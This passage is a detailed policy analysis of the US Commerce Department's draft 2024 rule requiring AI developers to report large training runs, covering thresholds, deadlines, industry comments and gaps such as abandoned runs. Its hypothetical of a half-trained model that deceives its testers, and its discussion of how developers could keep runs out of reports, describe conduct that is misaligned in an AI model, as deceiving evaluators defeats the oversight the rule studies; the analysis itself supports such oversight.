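No court appears to have ruled on whether section 705 covers AI reporting. Mehra, writing in the month of the revocation, discusses judicial review only as a possibility. Companies had little reason to sue over the survey. It was a single questionnaire with confidential answers, and a lawsuit would have publicly identified the company as one that BIS was questioning. Companies would have had more reason to challenge the quarterly rule, but it had no legal force while it remained a draft.

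If the rule had become final, a court could have judged each of its requirements separately. The court would probably have upheld the duty to report planned training runs, because it fits both the general power and the sentence on industry studies. Some of the testing questions, especially the open-ended category, would have been at greater risk of being struck down.

### Whether section 705 is in force today

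Congress has to renew the Defense Production Act periodically. The 2018 renewal ran out on 30 September 2025, and most of the government's powers under the Act ended that day. The Act was in force throughout the life of Biden's order, so this lapse had no part in ending the reporting duty. According to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone, the lapse came amid a debate over the Act's scope and possible reforms. It was at least the second in 40 years, after one from October 1990 to August 1991.

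| Date | Event | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most of the Act expires | None |
| 12 November 2025 | Trump signs Public Law 119-37 | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | The defence authorisation act for 2026 becomes law | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Trump signs the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 11 December 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025) gives the November date, and its *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) gives the extension to January. The 2026 update of that report covers the extension to September.

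The latest extension of the Defense Production Act moves its expiry to 11 December, under section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a bill text dated 2 August. The Congressional Record (2026) shows the House taking up the Senate's bill, which has a division of the same name, on 1 September. Trump signed the bill the next day, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). That article confirms the extension of an environmental fee power, which comes directly after the Act in the Senate text.

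Trump also invoked the Act after the old expiry date, on 22 October 2026, to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, The Straits Times, 2026). Section 705 is therefore in force, and the President could use it to question AI developers again without new legislation.

It is less clear what would happen to section 705 if Congress let the Act lapse again. The Congressional Research Service does not list it among the few sections exempt from the expiry date. Yet section 705 allows the President to demand information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On one reading, the extra two years mean nothing once the section itself has expired. On the other, Congress must have meant those words to have some effect, so the power to demand information survives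 the lapse. The six-week lapse in 2025 did not test the point for AI developers, because Biden's order had already been revoked.

The Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it through the defence authorisation bill for 2027 or another measure. Congress used that annual bill to renew the Act in December 2025. *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), a Legal 500 article of 29 October by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate had not yet passed the 2027 bill.

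## How would the draft rule of September 2024 have worked?

BIS designed the draft rule to replace a one-time questionnaire with regular reporting. It would have added section 702.7 to the agency's industrial survey regulations (15 CFR part 702). Every quarter, anyone conducting or planning a large enough training run, or acquiring a large enough computing cluster, would have emailed BIS a short notice, and BIS would have replied with detailed questions. Most of the text covers who would have had to send a notice and by when. BIS left the wording of the questions for later.

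### Who would have had to report

The duty would have applied to every "covered U.S. person", which BIS's Federal Register notice defines as any US citizen or lawful permanent resident, any individual located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. Universities and research centres would have counted, because BIS defined "company" to include any organised group of people, whether or not it is for profit.

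The definition included foreign branches, which are legally part of the company that owns them, so an American developer could not have avoided the duty by running the training from an office in London. But it did not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities. A parent company that gave a run to a subsidiary might have argued that no covered organisation was conducting it. American staff would still have been covered as individuals. Read literally, the definition would also have covered an American engineer at a foreign laboratory. BIS almost certainly did not want notices from individual engineers, but it did not exclude them.

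The definition did not cover foreign companies that rented American machines. The government was relying on its separate proposal for cloud providers to deal with those customers. The owner of the machines would still have had to report the cluster if it was large enough.

### What counted as an applicable activity

The draft rule would have required a covered person to send a notice if it was carrying out an "applicable activity" or planned to within six months. The two applicable activities were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above a set size.

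These tests resemble the order's interim thresholds (Federal Register, 2023), but BIS changed more than it acknowledged in its notice.

| | The order | The draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
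| Network links in the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the cluster | In a single data centre | No condition |
| Duty on clusters | To report acquiring, developing or possessing one | To report acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one |

The change from models to runs could have let developers avoid notifying BIS about some models that the order covered. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The order covers the model because its training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. If the two stages are separate runs, however, neither reaches the threshold and the developer has nothing to report. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, which describes both the whole sequence and each stage, so the definition does not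 settle how many runs there are. This ambiguity mattered little while the later stages of training were small, but it would have mattered more as developers spent a larger share of operations on reinforcement learning.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for internet and technology companies, complained that the definition lacked clarity and asked BIS to list the kinds of activity that companies did not have to report (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024).

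One advantage of counting by run was that someone who lightly fine-tuned a very large published model would have counted only the operations in the new run. Under the order's wording, they might also have had to count all the operations the original developer had used.

The draft rule would also have applied the threshold to a run of "any AI model", so nobody would have had to decide in advance whether a planned model met the order's five-part definition of a dual-use foundation model. The developer of a video generator trained above the threshold would also have had to send a notice. But the follow-up questions would have been about dual-use foundation models, so that developer might have had little to answer.

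Raising the network threshold would have excluded some clusters from the rule. Data-centre links commonly come in speeds of 100, 200 and 400 gigabits per second, and a cluster built on 200-gigabit links would have met the order's test but not the draft's. The draft did not specify whether to count a single link or all of a machine's links together. It measured computing speed "without sparsity", which excluded the higher speeds that manufacturers can advertise for chips that skip multiplications by zero. It did not specify whether to measure speed on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so the order's uncertainty on that point would have remained.

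Dropping the words about a single data centre would have widened the rule, because two sites joined by fast enough links could have counted as one cluster. Companies would have found it harder to stay under the limit by spreading machines across sites. BIS did not mention this change when it asked for comments on the new figures.

The new wording on possession caused confusion. "Coming into possession" describes an event, so a firm that had owned a large cluster for years might have thought it had nothing to report. Yet BIS's explanation of the rule covered companies that "have developed" such clusters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked in its comment letter whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had reported in an earlier quarter.

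### The quarterly timetable

Notices were due two weeks after the end of each calendar quarter, at a dedicated BIS email address.

| Notice due | Quarter just ended | Plans covered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | October to December | To 15 July |
| 15 April | January to March | To 15 October |
| 15 July | April to June | To 15 January |
| 15 October | July to September | To 15 April |

Companies would have filed a notice every three months covering the next six months, so a run planned well in advance would have appeared in two notices before it began. For example, a run long scheduled for 1 October would have been in the April and July notices. BIS could have used the second notice to see whether the plans had changed.

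A run that a company decided on quickly could have received much less attention. If the company made the decision on 16 April and started at once, BIS would have heard about it on 15 July, 90 days later. Ninety days is the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4.5's training. The draft also does not say what counts as a plan, so a company could have kept a run out of its notice by postponing the formal decision. It does define "knowledge", a term borrowed from the export-control regulations, but none of the requirements uses the word. It may be left over from an earlier version.

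BIS was inconsistent about whether companies had to report past activity. In its explanation of the rule, it told them to report activities that had occurred during the quarter as well as those they planned, but the paragraph of the rule that sets the timetable mentions only plans. A company would probably have reported both to be safe, since the basic duty to notify applied to anyone who "engages in" a run.

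After receiving a notice, BIS would have sent its questions. It set no deadline for itself, but the company's deadlines were short:

- 30 calendar days to answer the questions;
- 14 calendar days to resubmit an answer that BIS found incomplete, as many times as necessary;
- 7 calendar days to answer any follow-up question meant to clarify a response, with the option of asking for more time.

If BIS had received a notice on 15 April, sent its questions that day and responded at once to each submission, the company could have answered on 15 May, resubmitted on 29 May and clarified on 5 June, 51 days after the notice. The next notice would have been due on 15 July, so a developer with incomplete answers could have spent more than half of every quarter corresponding with BIS.

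A company with nothing further to report would have had to email an "affirmation of no applicable activities" in each of the seven quarters after its last notice of an applicable activity. A company that sent its last notice on 15 April 2025 would have sent affirmations from 15 July 2025 until 15 January 2027. It could then have stopped until it had a new activity to report. The draft does not mention cancelled runs.

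BIS also said that companies whose information had not changed since their previous report could simply send a short message saying so. This option appears in BIS's explanation of the draft rule but not in the text of section 702.7. CCIA asked for almost exactly this arrangement, so either its lawyers had overlooked the explanation or they wanted the option in the rule itself, where it would bind BIS.

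### What BIS would have asked

The questions had to address four topics, though BIS could add others:

- training work, whether under way or planned, and how the company protected it;
- who held the model weights, and how securely;
- red-team results and the related safety measures;
- "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or activities or risks that concerned national security.

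BIS wrote that section 4.2(a)(i) of the order "mandates" all four topics, but the order lists only the first three, and Commerce added the fourth. A few lines later, BIS describes cluster owners who also develop models as subject to "obligations 1–3, above", probably because someone inserted the fourth topic after that sentence was written. BIS may still have had the power to ask about it, since the Defense Production Act does not limit BIS to the order's list. But it was wrong to present the broadest and legally weakest of its questions as an instruction from the President.

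BIS also changed which test results companies would have to report. The order asked for results from tests based on NIST's guidance, and listed four dangers to cover until the guidance was ready. The draft dropped both the guidance and the list, and asked for results from any "relevant" red-team testing. Companies would have had to report a test for deception, which they could arguably have omitted under the order. Each company would also have decided which of its own tests were relevant.

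The list does not include clusters, even though the order required owners to report them and BIS had told the press that the rule was meant for cloud providers as well as developers. The rule would have let BIS add questions about a cluster's location and power, but would not have required it to.

Much therefore depended on the questionnaire. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body of nearly 400 companies, discussed it in unusual detail in *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). Its requests suggest that BIS's January 2024 survey asked about general performance benchmarks, dangerous-capability tests, and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA wanted BIS to ask whether a company had the right safeguards in place instead of focusing on a "pause" in development or deployment.

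The remark about pauses implies that BIS had asked when a company would halt work on a model for safety reasons. That would have been a question about company policy, and SIIA mentions no question about runs that had actually stopped. Its objection has some merit, since a developer can often deal with a danger without stopping. But a government preparing for dangerous models would want to know about a halt whatever the company thought of pauses.

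SIIA also wanted the questionnaire to allow open-ended answers and to be revised regularly as testing methods improved. CCIA asked BIS to write it through an open consultation. This was reasonable because the public had been invited to comment on the rule but could not see the questionnaire, its most demanding part.

### Did a count of operations make a good trigger?

An agency normally answers comments when it publishes its final rule, so BIS never had to respond to these. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in mid-November 2024, a month after the comment period closed.

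The most basic criticism was that compute was the wrong thing for BIS to measure. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar argued that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Hugging Face (2024), a company that hosts openly published models, also filed comments on the rule.

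Later models support the point about missed models. A threshold set between the operations used for GPT-5 and for GPT-4.5 would probably have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the better model at coding and search. The worry about open-source projects is less persuasive. Few such projects can afford a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, and the switch from models to runs meant that people who only adapt someone else's model would not have had to report. An organisation that carried out a run of that size would have had to report whether or not it published the weights.

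Omaar's objection also leaves open what should replace the count, because, as Heim and Koessler pointed out, nobody can test a model before it exists. The practical remedy for missed models would have been to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. BIS seems to have expected the opposite, because it wrote that future updates might limit the number of additional companies required to report.

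The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, accepted the rule's computing-power threshold. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) acknowledged that models were becoming more capable with less computing power, and proposed that companies also report unforeseen dual-use capabilities within a week of discovering them. This duty would have applied only to companies that the rule already covered, so a developer below the threshold would still not have had to report such capabilities.

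The institute also suggested, in a footnote, that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold for clusters than 10^20. It reasoned that a cluster of that speed could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a quarter, to the nearest order of magnitude. The exact figure is

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days at the theoretical maximum speed. At the 15 to 35% of peak that Denain and Wu assume, the same run would take between 11 months and a little over two years. To finish it in 91 days at those rates, a cluster would need a theoretical maximum of about 3.6 to 8.5 × 10^19. BIS's threshold was therefore somewhat too high for its purpose, but the institute's alternative would have been much too low.

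The trade bodies had a narrower concern, that companies might count operations differently. BIS had set one convention, that a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, but it had not said, for example, whether to include operations used to generate synthetic training data. SIIA and CCIA recommended the principles published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. SIIA reported that the forum's members had agreed on a proposed set since the January survey. A common method would have helped BIS as much as the companies, because near the threshold a small difference in counting could determine whether BIS learned of a run at all.

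### How often, and at what cost?

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It did not publish its method. SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber each divided 5,000 by 15 to get about 333 hours per company, which they considered too low. The Chamber described 333 hours as the most that BIS expected from a company, but it is only the average if 15 companies report. If five companies reported, the average would be 1,000 hours.

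The Chamber, which had surveyed its members, described the work most concretely. It said a company would need lawyers and staff from the teams that run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing. That is plausible, and so is the complaint that BIS had underestimated the burden. But none of the three gave its own estimate, so the size of any underestimate is unknown.

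SIIA added that the reports might especially burden start-ups. BIS had certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, because none of them could obtain that much computing power. But it defines a small business by revenue and staff, with limits of $47 million a year and 1,500 employees. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales could meet that definition and still train a frontier model, though it could also afford to prepare the reports.

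All three bodies wanted fewer reports. The Chamber asked for one a year, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted two. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30, and argued that quarterly reports would force BIS itself to review large amounts of information quickly.

Fewer reports would have given BIS less warning of training runs, because none of the three proposed that each notice cover a longer period. If companies had sent one notice each January covering plans until July, a company could have started a run in August and finished it in December without telling BIS beforehand. Two notices a year would have covered every month, but a run decided on just after one notice could have been almost over by the next. BIS could have reduced the work without losing this coverage by keeping the short quarterly notice and sending the full set of questions only once a year.

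### Would the answers have been safe?

Under the draft rule, companies would have emailed their notices to BIS, putting some of their most valuable secrets in a government inbox, though BIS had asked for advice on protecting the answers. SIIA thought email unsuitable because encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email gives little protection once an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested an online portal like the one the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses to collect statements from software suppliers, with the answers then kept in an isolated system. CCIA also wanted a safer method than email.

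SIIA and CCIA also asked BIS to collect as little information as possible, to limit what could be stolen. All three business groups wanted explicit protection from Freedom of Information Act requests. BIS had already promised to treat the answers as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but had not named the Freedom of Information Act.

### The case for asking more

The Future of Life Institute thought the draft was too narrow. It asked BIS to make the first notice cover everything a company had done until then, including its existing security measures, so that officials could understand new plans in context. It also asked for the raw data from red-team tests, the discarded anomalies, and anonymous profiles of the testers that listed their expertise and any conflicts of interest.

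The institute used an example to argue for reporting raw data. If a hundred biologists test a model and find that, on average, it gives 10% more help with making a weapon than other methods, ten of them may have got 20% more help and another ten none. The average hides the people who would worry a government most. The argument is sound, but a file showing which questions drew out the most help would itself be dangerous. As a fallback, the institute proposed reporting the range and distribution of results, which would have given most of the warning at much less risk.

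The institute also saw that BIS had no way to check what companies told it. It proposed a confidential channel for employees who thought a report was misleading, and a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Developers would have had to name the hardware they used, chip makers to report large sales, and data centres to report the chips they held. BIS could then have compared a developer's account with those of its suppliers. Later, chips would have confirmed their location by measuring how long signals took to travel to and from them.

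Some of this went beyond BIS's powers under section 705, which lets the government demand information but not dictate how companies design chips. The institute conceded that several of its proposals, such as requiring chips to run only approved software, might exceed the authority the order gave BIS. The employee channel was the cheapest of its ideas and needed no new technology. It would also have been the most likely way for BIS to learn about something a company had left out of its report.

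## Would the reports have shown that a run had been abandoned?

The draft rule did not require a developer to tell BIS that it had stopped a training run, or why. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) points out that a developer had to notify BIS if it conducted a large run or intended to, but dropping a planned run required no notice. BIS could therefore have discovered an abandoned run only indirectly, mostly by noticing that something in one filing was missing from the next. BIS never applied the rule, so any account of what the reports would have revealed is inferred from the wording.

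### Where a stopped run could have surfaced

The Federal Register notice contains a preamble, in which BIS explains what it meant, followed by the regulation itself, Section 702.7. Only the regulation would have bound companies, though a court may consult a preamble when a regulation is unclear. The two differ on several points that matter here.

| Place | Part of the notice | What a stopped run might look like there |
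|---|---|---|
| Next quarterly notice | Regulation | A run that was on the last list and is not on this one |
| Affirmation of no applicable activities | Regulation | An email stating that the company has nothing to report |
| "Additions, updates, or changes" | Preamble only | A change to the previous report |
| Answers on "ongoing or planned activities" | Regulation | Nothing, unless related work continues |
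| Answers on model weights | Regulation | A partly trained model that the company has kept |
| Answers on red-team results | Regulation | Test results, if the model counts as "developed" |
| Answers on other safety information | Regulation | Whatever BIS had thought to ask |

Companies would have sent BIS notices and affirmations without being asked. They would have answered BIS's questions only after notifying it of an applicable activity, and a company that had just abandoned its only large run would have had no such activity to report.

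### One run through the calendar

Suppose that the rule is in force in 2025 and that a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations to start on 1 May. Its cluster performs 2.5 × 10^19 useful operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H800 chips achieve at a quarter of their peak speed. The whole run should take

3 × 10^26 ÷ (2.5 × 10^19) = 1.2 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 139 days, ending in mid-September. On 28 May, staff find that the half-formed model is deceiving the people who test it. The run has used 6 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the plan, and the company stops it for good.

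What BIS sees depends on when the company made its plan and on what else it is training.

| Date | Planned in March, no other large run | Planned on 22 April, no other large run | Planned in March, other large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Notice lists the run | Nothing | Notice lists this run and another |
| 15 May | Answers describe the run as under way | Nothing | Answers describe both runs |
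| 15 July | Affirmation of no applicable activities | Nothing, or an affirmation if the company had filed a notice in an earlier quarter | Notice lists two runs, one of them new |

If the company made its plan in March, its answers of 15 May are accurate. By then the run has used about 3 × 10^25 operations and nothing has gone wrong. The run stops thirteen days later, which makes the answers out of date, but the company does not have to correct them because the draft's correction procedure applies only to a filing that was "incomplete when filed". BIS gets its first sign of the change on 15 July, 48 days after the run stopped.

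An alert official who compared April's notice with July's affirmation would realise that something had happened to a run that should have lasted until September. The company might have cancelled it, postponed it until after 15 January, shrunk it below the threshold or moved it to a foreign subsidiary. The affirmation would not show which of these had happened, or why.

A run's disappearance from the notices might not have stood out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, said in its comments to BIS that rapid progress makes it hard for developers to know everything they will be doing over the next six months (MIRI, 2024). If so, runs would often have been dropped for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or a better idea.

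BIS would have had two ways to find out more, both awkward. The draft rule let it ask at any time for clarification of earlier answers, so in July it could have asked the company to clarify its May statement that the run was under way. The company could have objected that the statement was clear but out of date. BIS could also have gone outside the rule and demanded an explanation under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Either way, an official would first have had to notice the gap and think it worth pursuing.

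If the company made its plan on 22 April, BIS would never learn of the run. By 15 July the company would have no plan to report, and no run above 10^26 operations, because the computation stopped at 6 × 10^25. It could truthfully affirm that it had no applicable activities. MIRI had a different worry about this window, that quarterly reporting might tempt laboratories to start risky runs just after filing a report.

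A developer with other large runs would have had to send a notice in July, which would have let BIS ask questions that it could not ask after an affirmation. But the notice would have been a weaker clue that a run had been abandoned, because the draft required a company to identify its planned activities but not to give each run's name, size or starting date. If the April and July notices each mentioned two training runs, BIS could not have told that one run had disappeared and another had been added unless the company labeled them consistently. The reports would probably have revealed least about the companies that train the most large models.

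### Did the rule cover what had already happened?

In the preamble, BIS asked for the past quarter's activities as well as plans, but the timetable in section 702.7 mentions only plans. In an article on the legal site Mondaq, lawyers at Arnold & Porter told clients that a notice would cover both.

The discrepancy matters for a run that a company stops late. In the example, the run would have passed 10^26 operations on 16 June. If the company had planned the run on 22 April and stopped it on 20 June, it would have conducted a reportable run within a single reporting period. Under the preamble's wording, the company would have had to include the run in its July notice, but under the narrowest reading of the regulation it would not.

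The discrepancy makes no difference for a run that stops at 6 × 10^25 operations. An applicable activity was a training run "using more than" 10^26 operations, and this one used fewer. BIS could have argued that the phrase refers to the number of operations a company intends to use. It must mean that while a run is in progress, or no run would be reportable until it had crossed the threshold. But once the company has stopped for good, it no longer intends to use more, and the number it used is a matter of record, so it would probably have won the argument.

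So an early failure was harder to see than a late one. This is partly tolerable, since models trained with more operations are usually more capable and more dangerous to lose track of. But almost no model then in use had passed the threshold, so a run abandoned somewhat below it, at 6 × 10^25 operations, could have produced a model as capable as some that companies were already selling.

### "Additions, updates, or changes"

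BIS came closest to requiring companies to report a cancelled run in the preamble, where it asked for "additions, updates, or changes" since the January 2024 survey. It used the same phrase there for companies that no longer met the thresholds, which were to submit seven affirmations that nothing had changed since their last report.

Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* interprets the rule as requiring companies to file quarterly reports describing any changes or new activities. On that reading, the example's developer could not truthfully affirm in July that nothing had changed, because its April notice lists a run it has since abandoned. It would have to disclose at least that it had called off the run.

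But the preamble contradicts itself. In its request for comments, BIS describes the affirmation as a statement that the company has no applicable activities. Section 702.7 uses that version and does not mention changes. A company that preferred to keep quiet could have complied with the regulation by sending an accurate email with almost no information. Even a company that accepted the duty to report changes might have met it with one sentence, because the notice did not require a reason.

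One industry proposal to reduce paperwork, CCIA's request for a simple affirmation that a notified activity was continuing, could have unintentionally made abandoned runs easier to detect. A developer that had stopped a run could not honestly have sent the affirmation, so it would have had to explain what had happened or leave the run noticeably unaccounted for.

### What the answers would have covered

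Even a company that received BIS's questions just after abandoning a run could have answered on three of the four required topics without mentioning that run.

The topic on training covered "ongoing or planned activities", and an abandoned run is neither. The wording also included activities "related to" training or developing a model, so a team still studying why the model had deceived its testers would arguably have been doing reportable work. If the company had closed the project and moved everyone to other work, it would have had no activity to report under this topic.

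The topic on weights applied to "any" dual-use foundation model, with no requirement that training be complete. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a company that kept one from 28 May would still have weights that a thief could steal and perhaps finish training. Such a copy fits BIS's definition of an AI model because it takes in inputs and produces outputs. Whether it is a *dual-use* model depends on its abilities. The reason for stopping would have supported that classification, because the draft's examples of dangerous tasks include evading human control through deception.

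Red-team results were different, because the draft asked for them only for a "developed" model. BIS did not define the word, which could cover any model a company had worked on. But elsewhere in the same list BIS wrote of "training, developing, or producing" models, which suggests that a developed model is one whose development is finished. On that reading, a company that stopped developing a model because of alarming test results could have withheld those results.

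Behaviour that an engineer happened to notice while watching the run might also have gone unreported, because the draft defined red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" and such an observation might not have counted as a test result.

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed rewriting this clause in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). It wanted BIS to put the order's four named dangers back into the regulation, and suggested that BIS ask how robust a company's methods were for detecting deceptive models. The new wording would have made the test results more useful, but it kept the word "developed", so it would not have settled whether a half-trained model counted.

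The remaining topic was other information about safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that concerned national security. A run abandoned because the model deceived its testers easily fits this topic, but the company had to disclose it only if BIS asked about it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, suggested in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that BIS clarify in the final rule what information it required.

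### Runs that stay under the threshold

A run that a company always meant to keep below 10^26 operations would never have appeared in a notice, whether the company finished it or not. Any numerical threshold excludes the runs below it, so a developer could benefit without trying to evade the requirement.

A cautious developer might approve its training in stages. It could authorise 9 × 10^25 operations, then review the model before deciding whether to continue to 3 × 10^26. The draft did not define a plan, so the company could reasonably say that it had not planned a run above the threshold until the model passed the review. If the review went badly, the company would have had nothing to report. Reviewing a model before training it further is good practice, but under the draft it could also have kept the government from learning about models that failed the review.

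The reports could also miss an abandoned run because it is unclear whether developers should add the stages of training together. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and plans another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, stops partway through reinforcement learning because the model has done something alarming. If it counts the stages separately, both runs are below the threshold, and it reports neither the completed run nor the abandoned one.

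The same ambiguity could mislead BIS about a much bigger model. A company might finish pretraining at 3 × 10^26 operations and abandon the model during fine-tuning. If it counted pretraining and fine-tuning as separate runs, its filings would show a large run that had ended on schedule.

As a partial remedy, MIRI suggested that BIS add a topic on computing clusters, including their usage, and ask providers about customers who stayed below the reporting threshold, since that might be a sign of evasion. Owners would also have had to estimate how much of each cluster was used to train models and how much to run finished ones. An official might then have noticed a sharp fall in training on 28 May. But a developer that stops one run usually has another use for the chips, and if it had started a new run the next day, the quarterly figures would hardly have changed.

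### Paused runs

If the company pauses its run on 28 May and intends to resume in September, it still plans to conduct a run above the threshold within six months, so it would have to include the run in July's notice. The entry could be identical to April's. BIS would learn of the pause only if it asked how far the run had progressed.

If the company intends to resume in February 2026, the run falls outside July's notice, which covers plans until 15 January, but would reappear in October's, which covers plans until 15 April. In between, BIS would have the same evidence as if the company had abandoned the run. If the company has no date in mind, this would remain true indefinitely, even though the company could still resume from the saved weights.

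A company could also use a pause to count one run as two. Suppose it finishes the model with only another 9 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.5 × 10^26. If it calls the training after the pause a new run, both runs are below the threshold. BIS would have had a good argument that continuing to train the same saved model is part of the same run, but the draft's broad definition of training does not settle the question.

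### How much more a shelved model would have revealed

Suppose instead that nothing alarming happens in May and the developer finishes the run on 16 September. It then tests the model, dislikes the results, and decides not to release it. BIS would have known much more about this model than about one the developer abandoned during training.

The April and July notices would have included the run. It would be over by October, and if the developer had no other plans, the difference between the preamble and the regulation would matter a great deal. Under the preamble's wording, the company would still report the run because it took place during the quarter. If BIS sent its questions on 15 October, the answers would be due by 14 November. They would have to cover the weights and the results of any relevant red-team tests, because the model would clearly have been developed by then.

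On the narrowest reading of the regulation, a company that plans nothing further only has to send an affirmation. BIS would then have no occasion to ask about the finished model, and a developer with a single large run might never have to report how that model performed in testing. This result is so at odds with BIS's reasons for writing the rule that a court would probably have followed the preamble instead. A carefully written final rule would have removed the doubt.

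Even then, BIS would not have learned that the company had shelved the model, because none of the four topics concerned release. An official might eventually have wondered why a finished model had not launched, but fine-tuning and testing can take months, so the lack of a launch would have meant little for the first quarter or two.

After that, BIS would have lost track of the model. SIIA asked BIS whether companies had to keep reporting models in continuous use, which the draft did not make clear. It was also unclear whether they had to keep reporting a shelved model that staff were using inside the company. If staff discovered a dangerous ability in it a year later, the company would have had no obvious duty to tell BIS, unless it was answering questions about another run at the time.

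### What BIS could have asked

Because the draft let BIS add questions beyond the four topics, much of this was within its power to fix without changing the rule. For every run in a company's previous notice that was missing from the current one, it could have asked:

- whether the company had completed, paused, reduced or cancelled the run, and on what date;
- how many operations the run had used by then;
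- whether the company stopped because of cost, faulty hardware, disappointing performance or the model's behaviour, and if the last, what staff had observed;
- whether any copy of the weights still existed, and who had access to it;
- whether the company had reused the model or its methods in another run.

The questions about a run's status and size would have had the strongest legal basis, because BIS could hardly assess what the industry was building from a list that included abandoned runs. The question about why a run was abandoned depended more on the draft's final topic, which had the weakest connection to the Defense Production Act. BIS could have defended that question by pointing out that if a developer abandons a model because it is too deceptive, that is relevant to whether military suppliers can rely on the next one.

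A questionnaire could not have solved the problem of timing. Nothing would have prompted BIS to send it to a company that had abandoned its only large run, and BIS would still have known nothing about a run that began and ended between two notices. The rule needed to change to cover those cases, and several groups that commented on it proposed changes that would have helped.

MIRI made the most direct proposal. It asked BIS to require prompt reports of "deviations from the stated plans" outside the quarterly timetable. Its example was a company that unexpectedly decides to train a model above the threshold, which MIRI thought should be reported within, say, one business week. Cancelling a planned run is also a deviation. With that deadline, BIS would have learned of the stop in the earlier example by 4 June instead of 15 July, and of a plan made on 22 April by 29 April, before the run began.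 MIRI also wanted BIS to monitor how accurately laboratories predicted their next six months, which would have required finding out which planned runs had not happened.

MIRI's suggested questions about emergencies were less useful for revealing abandoned runs. It wanted companies to describe how they would shut down dangerous development, who could make that decision, what criteria they would use, and whether they held drills. A company could have answered these questions fully without disclosing that it had recently carried out such a shutdown.

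The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS be able to request reports outside the quarterly schedule, because regular notices might miss sudden breakthroughs. That power would also have let BIS follow up on an unexpected affirmation without relying on a broad reading of the clarification clause. But BIS would have had to suspect something before using it, so it would not have exposed a run that BIS had never heard of.

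Other proposals concerned what a model could do, regardless of what had happened to its training. The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) set out a one-week limit for reporting unforeseen capabilities, which would arguably have covered a model that unexpectedly learned to deceive its testers. In *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting*, the non-profit Palisade Research proposed a five-day limit for reporting major improvements in capability with imminent implications for national defence. Under either proposal, BIS might have learned what had alarmed the staff without learning that the company had stopped the run.

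Palisade Research also wanted BIS to interview some employees from each developer every quarter. Employees who had spent a month on a run would probably have mentioned that it was abandoned, even if the question wasn't on a form. Interviews would probably have been the best way to discover runs too small or too brief to appear in any notice, but companies would have had to let their staff speak freely.

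The least burdensome fix was to amend the regulation so that each notice or affirmation had to list any previously notified run that the company had stopped or no longer planned, with the date and the reason. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, so the lists would have been short even if those companies changed their plans constantly. The requirement would have covered the run planned in March and the one hidden among a developer's other projects, but not the run planned on 22 April, which no notice had mentioned.

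## Which known troubled runs would the rule have reached?

Between 2024 and 2026, American developers had publicly known problems with at least four large projects: Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra, and a training run that OpenAI stopped in September 2026. BIS never applied the draft rule to any of them. This section assumes that the rule had been in force since the start of 2024, with the threshold at 10^26 operations throughout, and considers what BIS would have learned.

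Developers rarely publish how many operations they use to train a model, so the best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI multiplies the size of the model by the quantity of data, or the number of chips by the days they ran. When it lacks the figures for either calculation, it estimates the number of operations from the model's scores on standard tests.

| Model | Estimated operations | Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the threshold |
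|---|---|---|---|
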